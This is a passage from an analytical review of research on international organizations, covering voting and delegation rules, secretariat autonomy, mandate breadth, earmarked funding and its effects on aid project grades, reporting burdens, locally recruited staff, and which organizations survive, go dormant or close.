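The IMO is in the top tenth of the sample on pooling but delegates very little. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) is nearly the reverse. Its secretariat alone can propose policy in every field except peacekeeping, and private individuals can bring cases to its court, but its members have kept their vetoes almost everywhere. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scores close to zero on both measures. Across the whole sample in 2010, the correlation between pooling and delegation was only 0.14, so an IO's voting rules are a poor guide to how much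 power its staff and courts have.

States have slowly given up some control through both pooling and delegation. Among the 51 IOs that existed throughout 1975–2010, average pooling rose from 0.29 to 0.35 and average delegation from 0.16 to 0.24. But states seldom let anyone else take part in the final decision. Delegation averages 0.24 for making proposals and 0.05 for final decisions. A separate data set, *The International Authority Database*, shows that powers to monitor and enforce, which matter for verification, are relatively weak across IOs compared with powers to set agendas and settle disputes.

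An organization can have a high pooling score and still perform poorly. UNESCO has abolished the national veto in all six kinds of decision, which gives it one of the highest pooling scores, but it is among the twelve institutions with the lowest donor ratings. The scores also do not measure how often members vote.

### Majority voting and the number of decisions

Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, used these scores to test whether an IO's rules affect how many decisions it makes. They drew a stratified random sample of 30 IOs, split evenly between global and regional organizations, and between those with a specific task and those covering a wide range of subjects. They then counted the decisions each IO's main intergovernmental body made each year from 1980 to 2011, tens of thousands in all.

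The researchers compared each IO with its own past, because raw counts would mainly reflect differences between organizations such as the EU, which makes hundreds of decisions a year, and the International Whaling Commission, which makes about a dozen. Their short-term index compares a year's output with the previous three years, and their long-term index compares it with the average of all earlier years. A score above 1 means output has grown, but because the indices use logarithms, a score of 1.1 does not mean 10 percent more decisions. The regressions also include a separate term for each IO, so the estimates come from changes within organizations, whereas most of Lall's evidence comes from differences between them.

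Majority voting is associated with more decisions in the long run. A rise in pooling from 0.12 to 0.37, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, corresponds to a gain of 0.14 on the long-term index. In the short run, more majority voting helped only IOs that already used it a good deal. The long-run result remains positive but is no longer statistically significant without controls for events that affect all IOs in the same year.

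Delegation had the opposite effect from the one expected. A rise in delegation from 0.08 to 0.25 corresponds to a fall in the short-term index from 1.14 to 1.02. For the International Whaling Commission in 1991, that would have meant passing four resolutions instead of six. The exception was IOs that started with no delegation, which tended to make more decisions in the long run once they had set up a staff.

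Sommerer and colleagues suggest that overseeing independent bodies takes up time that governments could otherwise spend on decisions. Another explanation is that staff and courts now decide matters that governments used to decide, in which case fewer intergovernmental decisions may be what members wanted. The researchers reject this explanation because delegating the final decision has no significant effect. But few IOs delegate final decisions, so there is little variation to test. Delegating dispute settlement is associated with lower long-term output, as one would expect if courts were taking over some of the work.

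The result does not contradict Lall's finding about autonomy in practice and donor ratings, because Sommerer and colleagues measured written powers, including those of courts, and counted the decisions governments made.

### How the rules combine

Sommerer and colleagues also examined access for non-state actors, meaning the formal rights of charities, companies, scientists and similar groups to attend meetings, speak or even vote. On average, access has no clear effect on output, but the effect depends on the voting rule. When access rises from 0.17 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, the long-term index falls by 0.17 in IOs with the least pooling and rises by 0.24 in those with the most. This is probably because outside groups bring information and ideas for solutions, but a single government with a veto can block whatever they contribute. In the Andean Community, a regional bloc in South America,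 output fell after members widened access in 1997 and recovered after they extended majority voting in 2000.

The effect of delegation also depends on access. Delegation reduces output mainly where outside groups have few access rights, and increases it where they have a great many, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker for long-term output than for short-term output. The pattern fits Lall's finding that working alliances protect a secretariat. The third combination tested, pooling with delegation, gave no clear result in the main analysis.

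These estimates warrant some caution because IOs tend to change several rules at once. More than two-thirds of the reforms in the data altered more than one of the three features, and over half altered all three. With only 30 organizations, it is hard to tell which change had the effect.

Even if the estimates are right, more decisions need not mean better results. A resolution that renews a committee counts as much as one that creates an inspection system. An IO can also raise its score by splitting one decision into three, and states that lose a majority vote may ignore the outcome. Sommerer and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems, but they also give examples in which the count tracked a real change in whether states could agree. The Security Council became more productive in the 1990s because the great powers vetoed fewer proposals, and the WTO's output fell as its members became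 deadlocked over the Doha Round of trade talks. However, the World Health Organization's assembly doubled its output between 2000 and 2003, and donors later rated the organization poorly. The number of decisions is best read as a sign of whether an IO is deadlocked.

### What secretariats do with their powers

Two secretariats with the same formal powers can use them very differently. *Means of Bureaucratic Influence* (Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues, 2024) compared formal powers with working habits in nine secretariats, including those of the IMF, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR.

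The formal autonomy score runs from 0 to 8 and adds up eight items. Four concern the staff's capacity to form its own views: how many share a nationality, how many have permanent contracts, whether the organization's heads rose from within, and whether there is a central research unit. The other four concern the capacity to act on those views: control of the agenda, power to impose sanctions, number of staff per policy field, and sources of funding. This is much broader than the definition behind the delegation score, so an IO can rank high on one measure and low on the other.

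They measured working style using 124 interviews with people at the organizations' headquarters between 2015 and 2017. The interviews covered nine activities, such as looking for new problems to address, building support for a proposal and following up after a decision. Staff who did these things on their own initiative counted as entrepreneurial, and those who waited for instructions counted as servants.

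UNHCR has little formal autonomy. It has few permanent posts, no central research unit and weak sanctions, and it depends on about twenty donor countries. Its staff nevertheless described taking positions that clashed with donors' interests. They said they usually did this in private talks and criticized a government publicly only after those talks had failed. The ILO, the OECD, UNESCO and, with some reservations, the FAO have considerably more formal autonomy, but their staff mostly respond to requests. One ILO official said, "we are the pen holders, we do as told." Only the IMF clearly combines high autonomy with an entrepreneurial style.

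Bauer and colleagues conclude that formal autonomy does not determine style, and their nine cases are enough to show that the two do not always correspond. There is less support for the idea that weak secretariats compensate by being entrepreneurial. Among the cases they describe in detail, UNHCR is the main evidence for it. Earlier research had presented the secretariat of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe as an example, but its style is only moderately entrepreneurial in the comparison of all nine cases.

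The study also measures how much influence a secretariat could have, not how well it performs. Three of the four secretariats with the servant style (the FAO, the ILO and UNESCO) are among the lowest-rated institutions in Lall's data, which suggests that passivity may hurt performance. But the direction of causation is unclear. Bauer and colleagues think ILO staff are passive because nobody threatens their position. At the FAO, the passive style may instead result from the state control that Lall describes.

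### General-purpose and task-specific organizations

In *A Theory of International Organization*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) measure how many policy fields an IO's mandate covers separately from how open-ended its wording is. To count the fields, they check each IO against a list of 25, using eight legal, financial and organizational signs that the IO is responsible for a field. To assess the wording, they search founding documents for language that leaves the purpose open, such as the EU's "ever closer union". They call IOs with an open purpose general-purpose and the rest task-specific.

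| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Number of IOs in the data | 32 | 44 |
| Median number of members | 10 | About 100 |
| Average members gained per year | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Average policy fields added from founding to 2010 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Usual rule for admitting a member | Unanimity (28 of 32) | Majority vote (31 of 44) |

Hooghe and colleagues attribute the pattern to trust. States that sign an open-ended agreement cannot know what it will later require of them, so they want partners with similar values and institutions. A precise agreement on one problem requires its members to have much less in common, so it can include almost every state. In 2010, only four IOs fell in between, with 56 to 148 members. The UN is an exception to the pattern, since it has nearly every state as a member and deals with nearly every subject.

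Breadth also affects how much power states give up. In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) found that among 72 IOs in 2010, those with more policy fields delegated more and pooled less. A wide agenda allows so many possible deals that members need staff to prepare and order the proposals. It also makes a government more likely to be outvoted on something its voters care about, so governments keep their vetoes.

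Together with the findings on output, this suggests that breadth could indirectly make it harder for IOs to act, if members of broad IOs keep their vetoes and vetoes hold up decisions. Neither study tests this whole chain. Sommerer and colleagues included the number of policy fields as a control, expecting a wider agenda to raise output by making trades possible, but it had no significant effect in their main models.

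None of these data show whether the subjects in a mandate are related. An IO that covers fishing and marine pollution has the same count as one that covers fishing and refugees, though staff in the first can use much of the same knowledge for both. The counts also don't show how many staff an IO has for each field. Bauer and colleagues partly address this with an index item for staff per policy field, which gives full marks for 1,500 or more. By that measure, an IO that takes on new fields without hiring loses capacity even if its formal powers stay the same. This is a reasonable assumption, but they build it into their index without testing it.

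### Overlapping mandates

Broad mandates tend to overlap, which lets states take an issue to whichever IO suits them. In the 1980s the United States and other exporters of patented and copyrighted goods wanted stronger intellectual property rules. Developing countries had resisted these in the World Intellectual Property Organization, so the exporters moved the issue to the trade talks that later created the WTO. There they could offer access to their markets in return, and the WTO's dispute settlement procedure covered the resulting agreement.

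This case supports two opposite conclusions. The first organization lost its central role in a subject it was set up to handle, and poorer countries lost the forum they preferred. But states reached an agreement with stronger enforcement because the trade talks covered enough subjects for them to exchange concessions.

There is little statistical evidence on the effects of overlap between IOs. Sommerer and colleagues found that an IO's output grows more in the long run when more IOs operate in its region, whereas earlier work found that economic IOs struggled to stay active beside others with similar agendas. But Sommerer and colleagues counted the organizations in a region whether or not they did the same work. Higher output is also weak evidence of healthy competition, because output would also rise if several IOs passed resolutions on the same problem.

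### The UN's 40,000 mandates

The UN has begun to treat the number of decisions it makes as a problem. Its main intergovernmental bodies have adopted more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946, according to the United Nations' *Mandate Implementation Review* (2025). The review is part of UN80, a reform programme that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in March 2025. The problems listed in the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* summary include duplicate mandates in different bodies, poor coordination, uneven review and a growing gap between what members ask for and what they pay for. One proposed remedy is to put expiry clauses in new resolutions, according to IISD's *UN80 Initiative Launches Report Reviewing Implementation of Mandates*.

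On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on how the UN should create, carry out and review mandates, and extended the working group that had prepared it. Global Issues' *UN80* (2026) reports a vote of 168 to 4 with no abstentions. Such a large majority shows that members agree there is a problem, but earlier agreement did not solve it. According to the 2025 review, an attempt about twenty years ago "did not yield the envisioned results" and the same problems have since grown worse.

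The figure of 40,000 counts documents adopted over eight decades, many of which repeat or replace earlier ones. The review comes from the Secretariat, which has its own reasons to want fewer instructions and more money. Breadth is also only one possible cause. Resolutions pile up because they are easy to pass and rarely expire, which could happen in an IO with a single subject. An index of output growth would have counted much of this accumulation as good performance.

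### How strong is the case for a narrow mandate?

The evidence that narrow mandates improve performance is weak. Lall's estimate is too imprecise to show whether they do, and the narrow funds that donors rate highly also do a different kind of work from most IOs. The data from Hooghe and colleagues cover how states design IOs, not how well IOs perform, and the UN review doesn't compare the UN with a narrower organization. Researchers have also compared survival rates by type of mandate, but an IO can survive for decades while doing very little.

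Better evidence supports the more limited claim that states that differ widely are more willing to join an IO, and to accept majority votes in it, when its task is specific than when its purpose is open-ended. A narrow mandate may therefore be worth having for the sake of wide membership and workable voting rules, even if it does not directly improve performance.

The argument for a broad mandate is partly about bargaining, as the intellectual property case shows, and partly about adapting to problems that the founders did not foresee. Article 352 of the EU's treaty lets the Union act where the treaties set a goal but provide no power to reach it, but only if every government in the Council agrees and the European Parliament consents. The members have therefore kept their vetoes over decisions that would widen the mandate.

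An IO with a narrow mandate can also adapt if its members want it to. States set up the IMO in 1958 to make shipping safer, and gave it responsibility for marine pollution only after the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* was wrecked in 1967. The new task was close to the old one and involved the same ships.

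## Evidence from aid projects on earmarked money and staff discretion

Researchers who compare whole organizations have trouble separating the effects of an IO's management from the effects of the kind of work it does. Aid projects allow a finer comparison. The World Bank has carried out thousands of them under the same charter and board, paying for some entirely from core funds and for others partly from earmarked ones, and evaluators grade the projects when they end. Researchers can therefore compare earmarked and core-funded projects within one organization, and control for differences between countries, sectors and years of approval by giving each country, sector and year its own term in the regression. If projects in Chad get grades half a point below the average, for example, the term for Chad accounts for that half point, so it isn't counted as an effect of earmarking.

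Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg calculate in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023) that earmarked money rose from almost nothing in 1990 to more than half of development organizations' resources by 2020. Core funding stayed roughly level, so most of the earmarked money added to it rather than replacing it. Some agencies now have little money they can spend as they choose. The UN Development Programme received $15.6 billion for 2022–23, of which only $1.2 billion, about 8 percent, was core funding (UNDP 2024).

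### Grades and supervision costs

Heinzel and colleagues studied 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020 by the World Bank, the African, Asian and Caribbean development banks, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that lends to poor rural areas. They counted a project as earmarked if any of its money was. They measured performance by the grade for the organization's own work, meaning how well its staff designed and supervised the project. Evaluators give separate grades for whether the project met its objectives and, at the World Bank, for whether the borrowing government did its part. Grades run from 1 to 6, and the study converted those from banks with shorter scales.

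At the World Bank, earmarked projects score on average 0.06 points lower than comparable core-funded ones. This difference is small, equivalent to one earmarked project in seventeen scoring a full grade lower and the rest scoring the same. The difference in supervision costs is much larger, with the Bank spending about 1.5 times as much to supervise an earmarked project. That figure is based on roughly 3,090 projects and doesn't include other project costs.

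The extra spending may partly explain why the grades fall so little. In ordinary investment projects, the Bank spends much more on supervision when the money is earmarked. It has less room to add staff time in budget-support loans, which go straight into a government's budget, and the loss in grades appears to be larger there. Neither loss is statistically significant once Heinzel and colleagues split the sample this way, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

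A more basic worry is that donors earmark money for projects they favor for political reasons, and that these projects would have gone badly however the Bank paid for them. To address this, Heinzel and colleagues use the share of loans of the same type and year that were earmarked as an instrument for whether a project was earmarked. Donors put trust-fund money (the World Bank's form of earmarked money) into about 80 percent of traditional investment loans but only about 35 percent of loans that support policy reforms, so the share helps predict whether a project is earmarked. It should be unrelated to whether donors favor that particular project for political reasons. Earmarked projects still do worse by this method.

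The weak point is that some types of loan go better than others, which the researchers partly address by controlling for the average performance of other loans of the same type and year. But by their own check, the result for grades would no longer hold if the instrument had a direct effect on grades only 15 percent as large as the estimated effect of earmarking. For supervision costs, 6 percent would be enough. The researchers consider this uncertainty acceptable, but the margin is thin for a causal claim, and the simple comparison within countries, sectors and years is probably the better evidence.

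Results outside the World Bank are mixed. Earmarked projects received lower grades at all three regional banks, but the difference is statistically significant only at the African one, and the sample includes only 14 projects from the Caribbean bank. At IFAD, earmarked projects received slightly higher grades, though the difference could be due to chance. Heinzel and colleagues suggest that IFAD differs because its members can raise their core contributions without keeping to fixed shares, so donors have less reason to earmark.

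All these grades come from the lenders' own evaluation systems. Generous grading would bias the comparison only if evaluators were more generous to one group of projects than the other. The researchers checked for this using a more neutral measure, the number of targets each project reached. The grades of earmarked projects were no further from that measure than the grades of other projects.

The same study finds no clear effect of earmarking on the grades for project *outcomes*. With earmarked money, the Bank's staff seem to do their part slightly worse and at greater expense, but the projects seem to meet their objectives about as often.

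### Three thousand reports a year

The proposed explanation is mostly about paperwork. An organization pools its core contributions and accounts for them as a whole. A donor that earmarks money usually wants its own report, often with its own indicators, and sometimes sends people to check that the spending matches what the project delivered. In 2016 WHO prepared 2,301 interim reports and 699 final reports for individual donors, more than eight a day. *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya 2023) cites this figure and quotes an assessment of UN Women that found reliance on earmarked funds led to short-term contracts and a risk of burnout among staff. Raising the money also takes work, and few World Bank trust funds pay the full cost of supervising what they finance.

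A second explanation is that the agency cannot move earmarked money when circumstances change. WHO could not use earmarked funds to respond to the 2014 Ebola epidemic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, humanitarian agencies with flexible multi-year funding were able to shift some of their work to health care and hygiene.

The evidence for the paperwork explanation is indirect, because none of these studies measured the hours staff spent on reports and related them to performance. The most useful evidence is on co-financing, in which a donor pays for part of a project without setting up a trust fund. This should involve less administration, and Heinzel and colleagues find no loss in grades. But supervision costs rise with co-financing too, which suggests that having several funders is expensive even without the special reports.

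### Whole organizations again

Project data can miss damage that spreads across an organization, such as when a planning department spends its time on donor relations. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya therefore compared IOs rather than projects, using 64 assessments of 32 IOs that the donor network MOPAN made between 2009 and 2021. Because MOPAN changed its methods, they compared each IO only with others assessed in the same way.

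The study reduces MOPAN's many indicators to two scores. Process performance covers strategy, management, partnerships and learning from evaluation. Outcome performance covers results, their relevance and whether they last. When the earmarked share of the budget is 30 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), process performance is 0.40 points lower, over a third of its standard deviation. The uncertainty range for that difference is 0.13 to 0.66 points. Earmarking has no significant relationship with outcome performance.

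This agrees fairly well with the World Bank result. Earmarking there was associated with a lower grade for the staff's design and supervision of projects, which is closer to process than to results, while the grade for outcomes did not clearly change. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya offer two reasons why process might suffer without any visible effect on results: recipient governments also influence results, and scores for a whole organization may be too noisy to show an effect.

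How the scores were built is a third reason for caution. They come from factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for many related marks. The factor called outcome performance rises with good marks for results but falls with good marks for evaluation and evidence-based planning, so it is closer to a measure of results relative to procedures than of results alone. This may be why the Asian Development Bank ranks near the top on process and near the bottom on outcomes, while the International Organization for Migration does the reverse. A finding of "no effect" on such a score is weak evidence on whether earmarking harms results.

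The sample is also small, with only 46 assessments in the regressions, because data on funding or other traits were missing for the rest. The instrument for earmarking here is competition among agencies. If many agencies do similar work, donors can insist on earmarking and take their money elsewhere when an agency refuses. Earmarking is still associated with lower process scores in most versions of this test, but the association is not significant in the version with the fullest set of controls. Competition might also harm an agency directly, as Reinsberg and Siauwijaya describe rivals withholding information from one another.

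Causation could run the other way if donors earmark money to push badly managed agencies into reform. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya find this less plausible, because long reforms need flexible money and donors can leave an agency they have given up on. If donors instead gave more earmarked money to agencies with good results, the earmarked share would rise at the best agencies, which could hide any real harm earmarking does to outcomes.

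An IO can perform well even when donors earmark most of its money. Donors earmark about 92 percent of the WFP's funding, and Reinsberg and Siauwijaya's model gives it a process score well below average. Yet it was among the best-rated organizations in Lall's data, and its staff controlled the agenda in practice. Donors that tie their money to "food for Yemen" still let the agency decide how to buy and deliver the food, and may want little more than that. At least in relief work, an IO can have independent staff without much control over its budget.

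### Income and development near the projects

Because grades are opinions, two further studies looked for effects in the places where the money went. Heinzel and Reinsberg (2024), in *Trust funds and the sub-national effectiveness of development aid*, divided the developing world into squares of 50 by 50 kilometres and tracked estimates of economic activity in each. They compared squares with and without an active project over time, using the 681 World Bank projects approved between 1995 and 2014 that aimed to produce economic growth fairly quickly, such as road, power and farming projects. Activity was about 10 percent higher around core-funded projects and about 5 percent higher around trust-funded ones.

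Both numbers look too large to be the effect of a project alone. A 10 percent rise in the whole economy of 2,500 square kilometres is a lot to expect from one road or power line. The method assumes that squares with projects would otherwise have grown like the others. But Heinzel and Reinsberg found that places where the Bank had approved a project but not yet spent anything were already growing faster, which suggests that this assumption is wrong. When they compared active projects with these places, the advantage of core funding shrank from "twice as effective" to about 20 percent in the most cautious estimate.

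Evidence from the UN Development Programme (UNDP) supports the same conclusion. *Core funding and the performance of international organizations* (Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria 2024) examined up to 3,590 UNDP projects in 128 countries. Projects with more core funding were smaller but met more of their objectives, and the surrounding regions scored higher on an index of income, health and education. The link with objectives is more credible than the link with regional development, because a region's health and schooling depend on far more than a UNDP project.

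A recent MOPAN assessment of UNDP is consistent with this evidence. UNDP reached on average over 90 percent of its targets in 2022–24, but MOPAN judged its performance solid for outputs and weaker for outcomes. One would expect this result from an agency that depends on earmarked projects and can show each donor what its money bought, but also from almost any aid agency, because outputs are easier to achieve than outcomes.

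Most of this work comes from a small group of researchers around Bernhard Reinsberg. The University of Glasgow's *Resourcing International Organisations* describes the four-year programme that produced the studies. It also describes a public data set, which Reinsberg, Heinzel and Siauwijaya compiled in *Tracking earmarked funding to international organizations*. Because the studies share sources and assumptions, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be.

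### Why donors earmark anyway

These studies do not refute donor governments' reasons for wanting control. Parliaments and auditors ask what the money achieved, and a government that paid into a common pool cannot point to a specific project it funded, such as a clinic. Surveys find that voters in donor countries prefer earmarked contributions because they worry about how international organizations spend money.

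Earmarked funds have mostly added to core funding rather than replaced it, so without earmarking some projects might not exist. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya address this with a calculation for the WFP. If donors earmarked 62 percent of its money instead of 92 percent, their model predicts a process score about 0.4 points higher, and the agency's budget would have to fall from $4.8 billion to about $134 million to cancel the gain. They conclude that less earmarking would be worth some loss of income. But the calculation measures only the quality of procedures, and a 97 percent budget cut would also greatly reduce the number of people the WFP could feed.

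If the extra money does come with somewhat worse management, many IOs would still be sensible to accept it. The case against earmarking is stronger where it replaces core money, or where donors use it to change what the organization does. Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) reports that even donor countries with mainstream governments increasingly use earmarked money to curb migration, and that IOs short of funds are under more pressure to please their remaining donors. A member that could not win a majority for a new policy in the governing body can use earmarking to fund it directly. Reinsberg and Heinzel (2026), in *Siloes of influence*, see the same pattern with staff whom governments place in IOs through their own programmes.

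In the Grand Bargain of 2016 and the UN Funding Compact of 2019, donors promised more flexible money in return for more transparency and a clearer focus on results from agencies. Many of the policymakers involved say that the agencies made progress but the donors did not keep their promise. Sweden and Belgium are exceptions, with policies that limit earmarking as far as possible.

### When reporting gets in the way

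Donors can also constrain an organization without earmarking, by demanding measurable results. Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, argues that this does the most harm in unpredictable places. Field staff know things that headquarters can't easily check, such as which minister is about to lose his job. Under tight control they can't act on that knowledge, so they have little reason to gather it. They also learn to work toward the target, which may have little to do with the project's purpose. Honig accepts that loose control has drawbacks too, because staff can be corrupt, biased or wrong. But he argues that discretion becomes more valuable, relative to these drawbacks, as conditions become harder to predict.

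He tested this on over 9,000 projects of nine aid agencies in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013, part of a larger database of more than 14,000. The agencies include the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, but also national ones such as Germany's KfW. Leaving out the controls, the model is

project grade = b₁ × fragility + b₂ × (fragility × autonomy)

Fragility is a published index of how unstable a country is, used here as a proxy for unpredictability. Autonomy runs from 0 to 1 and combines how secure an agency is with its political overseers and how readily it gives up control. The effect of one more point of fragility is b₁ + b₂ × autonomy. Honig expected b₁ to be negative, because projects do worse in fragile countries, and b₂ to be positive, because autonomy reduces the decline.

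Both expectations held. For the least autonomous agency, the model predicts that a project's grade, on a six-point scale, falls by roughly 0.05 points for each additional point of country fragility. For the most autonomous agency, the fall is roughly 0.006 points. In 2014, Armenia had a fragility score of 7 and Nigeria had 17. The model predicts that a project in Nigeria will get a grade over half a point lower than one in Armenia for the least autonomous agency, but only about 0.06 points lower for the most autonomous.

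Honig looks at how each agency's own grades change between easier and harder countries, because agencies have different standards and a 4 from one may be worth a 3 from another. This removes the bias from an agency that grades all its projects too generously by the same amount, but it also means the regressions cannot show whether autonomous agencies do better overall. The result holds when he accounts for who carried out the evaluation, and he found no sign that autonomous agencies avoid the riskier countries or sectors.

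The small number of agencies is a bigger problem than the number of projects. Each agency has a single autonomy score for the whole period, so there are at most nine different values. If the autonomous agencies also had more experienced people in fragile countries, for example, it would be hard to separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of experience. Honig also built the score indirectly, from surveys of donor practices such as whether an agency used the recipient's own procurement system and paid out money on schedule. It does correlate at 0.73 with a small survey of aid experts that measured autonomy more directly.

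The article's evidence on work whose results are hard to measure comes from interviews. In the 2000s the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), two national agencies that foreign ministries have since absorbed, both tried to improve local government in South Africa. Congress had earmarked perhaps three-quarters of USAID's budget, and the agency's officials felt under constant threat. USAID's project sent trainers to municipalities for a day or less and counted who attended, which one participant called counting "bums on seats". DFID placed advisers in town halls for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported against.

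The USAID project met its numerical targets, but even people who worked on it doubted that the training had achieved much. DFID's project wasn't very successful either, but its advisers did change how some municipalities worked. South Africa was fairly predictable, so Honig treats the case as a hard test for his theory. The case may be better evidence about measurement than about unpredictability. The two projects also differed in design, and advisers who stay for years would probably achieve more than visiting trainers under any reporting system.

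### Locally recruited staff

If discretion is valuable because of local knowledge, offices with more local employees should do better. Eckhard, Korb and colleagues tested this in *The Power of Locality* (2025), using 16 years of data from five organizations of the UN system. They matched staff records for field offices with 5,176 project evaluations and trained a language-processing model to turn the written evaluations into scores, which let them include agencies that do not publish grades. Offices with a higher share of locally recruited staff had better project scores. Interviews in Lebanon suggested that this was because these employees understood local politics and could get access that foreigners could not.

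IOs have often worried that local staff will favor their own group or steer contracts to friends. Such bias did affect peacekeeping in Kosovo. But an earlier study of World Bank procurement, which Eckhard and colleagues cite, found fewer warning signs of corruption where national staff were in charge of oversight. Even so, the local share of UN bodies' staff fell from 69 percent in 2007 to 63 percent in 2022.

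Honig's argument implies that local staff should help most in the most fragile countries, but the benefit there was smaller. Local employees in such places may face more pressure from armed groups or officials. Agencies may also pull foreign staff out of the most dangerous areas, so that a high local share is a sign of an office in trouble. Selection could affect the results elsewhere too, since agencies do not choose their mix of staff at random, and a country with many qualified applicants is probably also an easier place to run a project.

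### Does this apply outside aid?

This evidence, like most of Lall's, comes from organizations that run or fund projects in poorer countries. Some of it should also apply to a body that sets standards or checks compliance, because separate reports for each donor take up staff time in any organization. The argument for discretion applies less easily, because an inspector who adapts the rules to one country gives every other country a reason to complain, while an aid worker can adapt a project to one town without harming the next. Honig expects tight control to work better where tasks need to be done the same way each time. Much of an inspector's work is of that kind, though deciding where to look is not.

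Earmarking might also do more damage in AI oversight than in aid. When Norway pays for schools in Malawi, no other government has much reason to object. If one state paid an inspectorate to examine its rival's facilities, the rival could fairly question the findings, even if the inspectors had done their work perfectly.

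## Which organizations survive, go dormant or close

Donors grade the organizations they still fund, and evaluators grade projects that were carried out, so neither kind of evidence includes IOs that have closed or barely operate. A feature common among good performers explains little if it is just as common among IOs that failed. Several political scientists have therefore traced what happened to IOs after their founding, including those that failed.

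### Active, dormant and dead organizations

North African governments founded the Arab Maghreb Union in the late 1980s to integrate their economies. It stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency, and did not meet in full again until 2012. A widely used data set records it as existing throughout.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to separate IOs that function from IOs that merely exist. She studied 70 organizations that aim at free trade among their members, or at something more ambitious, and gave each a status for every year it existed between 1948 and 2013. The status depends on whether the *Yearbook of International Organizations* lists the IO as active and on how much its members trade with one another. She compared that trade with the predictions of a gravity model, a standard equation that estimates trade between two countries from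 the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, language or colonial past. She calls an IO a "zombie", or dormant, if it keeps going while its members trade less than predicted.

| Status | Activity in the year | Trade among members | Share of the data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | At least one meeting | As predicted or higher | About 52% | Southern African Development Community (SADC) |
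| Dormant | Some activity | Lower than predicted | About 38% | Black Sea Economic Cooperation |
| Dead | None, or no entry in the *Yearbook* | Any level | About 10% | Mano River Union (West Africa) until 1992 |

The percentages pool all the years, so they don't mean that 38 percent of these IOs were dormant at any one time. An IO can recover. The Mano River Union moved from dead to dormant when it began to meet more often, and the Arab Maghreb Union counts as active again from 2013.

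Trade is a rough test of whether an IO is working. Neighbours may trade heavily because of another agreement, or very little because of a war that no secretariat could have stopped. Gray accepts that trade cannot show what an IO achieved, and treats the prediction as a minimum standard. The test also misses IOs that have taken on other work. The Economic Community of West African States never did much to free trade, but it built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Still, Gray's scores agree closely with three earlier measures, two by other researchers and one from expert surveys she ran with a colleague.

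### Good staff with room to act

Gray expected an IO to stay active if its staff could make policy and it could attract good people. She scored each IO's actual autonomy from 0, for an IO with no institutions above its member states, to 5, for one where such institutions make the main decisions. An IO whose secretariat only gathers information and gives advice scores 2, and the European Union scores 4.

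Comparable data on staff quality don't exist, so she used the hardship allowance that the US State Department pays its employees in the secretariat's city, relative to other secretariat cities in the region. SADC is based in Gaborone, Botswana, where there is no allowance. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, which has many of the same members, is based in Lusaka, Zambia, where the allowance rose from 10 percent of salary in 1997 to 20 percent in 2007.

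As Gray expected, IOs with more autonomy and those based in more attractive cities were more likely to be active, even after she accounted for the members' wealth, conflicts and voting at the UN, and for the IO's age and ambitions. The model with both predictors uses only 562 yearly observations, because the allowance data begin in 1997.

The Caribbean Community shows how location might matter. Its founders put the secretariat in Georgetown to honour Guyana's prime minister, when the country was fairly prosperous. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, and Georgetown became dangerous. A 2012 report for the organization found that the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts and that young recruits stayed only long enough to improve their CVs.

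This case is good evidence against the suspicion that states put an IO in an unattractive city because they already expect it to fail. It is weaker evidence against the objection that crime and poverty around the headquarters could hold back regional cooperation even if the staff were excellent. Gray got similar results when she replaced the allowance with a city's flight connections, but well-connected cities also differ from others in many ways. There are also clear exceptions, such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which counts as active even though it scores only 1 for autonomy and has its secretariat in Jakarta, where the allowance was 25 percent.

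The autonomy result is probably the more useful of the two. Lall found that IOs with more autonomy in practice got better donor ratings, and Gray reaches a similar conclusion with different organizations and a measure that doesn't depend on donors' opinions. Both results have the same weakness, because governments that value an IO may leave its staff alone and also make sure that it keeps working.

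*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026), a policy brief for the United Nations University, offers a test that works outside trade. The test compares an IO's meetings and activities with its own past, and distinguishes four states: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. A stagnant IO has not necessarily failed, because an IO that keeps meeting retains its legal authority and institutional memory, and can use them when politics changes. The brief also separates IOs whose members have lost interest from IOs whose staff lack capacity, since more money will not help the first kind. However, an IO that has never done much will look healthy on this test as long as it does no less than before.

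### How many have ended

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) tracks 561 IOs founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218, or 39 percent, had ended by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within two decades. Many ended around the world wars. In the 1940s, 29 percent of existing IOs ended, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s and 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

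The 39 percent figure overstates how many IOs closed without a successor or merger, because 101 of the 218 were replaced by a successor or merged into another IO. In 1975, for example, two European organizations for rockets and space research combined to form the European Space Agency. Another 58 IOs were dissolved outright, 48 lapsed through inactivity and 4 reached the end date in their treaties. Those three groups make up about a fifth of all the IOs in the data.

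Researchers use survival analysis to find out which traits are associated with an IO ending. They follow each IO from its founding, estimate the risk that an IO still in existence will end in a given year, and compare that risk between IOs with and without a trait. They include surviving IOs by counting them as having lasted at least until the data end.

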